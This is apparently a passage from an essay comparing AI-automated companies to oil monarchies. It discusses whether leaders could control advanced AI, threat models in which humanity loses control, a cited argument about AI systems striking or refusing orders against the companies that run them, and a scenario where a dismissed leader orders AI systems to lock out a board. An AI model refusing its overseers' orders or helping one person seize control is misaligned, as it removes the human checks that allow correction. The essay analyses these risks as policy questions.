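An oil state's ruler controls the oil, but the leader of an automated AI company might not control its AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by what they expect from AI far more capable than people. Some think that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else, which assumes that the builders can control it. Others think that humanity will lose control and may become extinct. If the second group is right, the company's leader is the wrong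 thing to worry about, because he would be as powerless as everyone else.

Drago and Laine take this risk seriously, and preventing AI catastrophes is the first item in their programme. They add that this work would also remove one of the main arguments for putting AI under central control. Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that obedient systems would not solve the problem, because each could follow its instructions while companies and governments gradually stopped serving people. Leaders might also hand more and more decisions to AI because checking everything would make them too slow to compete. On this view, a leader could keep the title and the income but have little idea what the company was doing.

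AI systems that refused orders could in theory restrain a leader as staff do now. Bayesian Investor's *Should you honor an AI's picket line* (2026) raises this possibility but explains why it is unlikely to work soon. A company could respond to a strike by restoring its AI systems from backups, and the strikers would have to win over the restored copies or rely on human help. Current systems also struggle to coordinate with each other and have little ability to make their own goals last. Even if they could strike, their reasons might have nothing to do with the public.

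The other main objection is that competition among companies building similar models will keep any of them from behaving like an oil monarchy. Drago and Laine also expect several strong rivals. They think progress will depend on data and robots that no company can get quickly, so the first to automate AI research would not pull far ahead. They reject the opposite view, that one winner might free the world from competition, because nobody could correct a winner who turned out to be corrupt.

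Competition among AI companies is a much stronger objection to the claim about leaders than to the claim about governments. If customers can choose among five companies, each company's leader has to keep prices low and models good. But all five companies may replace their staff, and so may their customers, in which case workers would lose their power over employers in general. Competition would speed this up, because a company that kept employing people out of kindness would have higher costs. The disagreement over whether a small lead can grow without limit is therefore crucial to the claim about leaders but matters much less to the claim about governments.

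Automation may also come more slowly than either claim assumes. Drago and Laine say that regulation, unions, skeptical managers and a lack of competitive pressure could delay it, among other things, and that long-term planning and taste might give human chief executives an advantage for years. Lovely reports growing talk that AI could fully automate AI research during 2026, but expects it to take longer. A delay gives staff more time to bargain, though DeepMind's experience suggests that time alone does not help them much.

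### Seizing power and keeping it

If automation works like oil, and mainly protects leaders who already have unchecked power, it should matter most in companies where one person controls the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, who has that control at Meta, changed course after its shares fell in 2022, possibly because Meta needed valuable shares to pay its engineers. If it had few engineers to pay, he would have one less reason to listen to shareholders. His legal powers would stay the same, but fewer people could put pressure on him over how he used them.

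Automation could instead weaken a leader whom a board can dismiss. If AI systems had done the work at OpenAI in 2023, the directors who dismissed Altman could have kept the company running without the staff who threatened to follow him. Staff could no longer save a popular leader's job, whether the board was right or wrong to dismiss him. Automation would therefore strengthen whoever had legal control when it happened, which might be a founder, a charity or a trust, depending on the company.

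This depends on the AI systems obeying whoever has legal control. A dismissed leader who still had the passwords could order the systems to lock the directors out, and there might be no engineers left to refuse. Oil states offer little evidence about this kind of seizure of power, because oil can't carry out orders. Income alone would not be enough to seize a government either, since a leader would also need force or the help of people who command it. AI could conceivably provide the force, but studies of oil states can't show how likely that is.

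In 2025 the research organisation Forethought studied how a small group might use AI to take power. It recommended that AI developers publish their safeguards, assess the risk inside their own organisations and share information with trusted outsiders. *The coup that arrived early* objects that these proposals assume more time to prepare than may remain, because part of the change has already happened. Checks on who can instruct the AI systems are easiest to set up while a company still has engineers to build them and colleagues to notice if someone removes them. A board that wants to keep its power of dismissal after automation would have to ensure beforehand that no single person can secretly change what the systems do.
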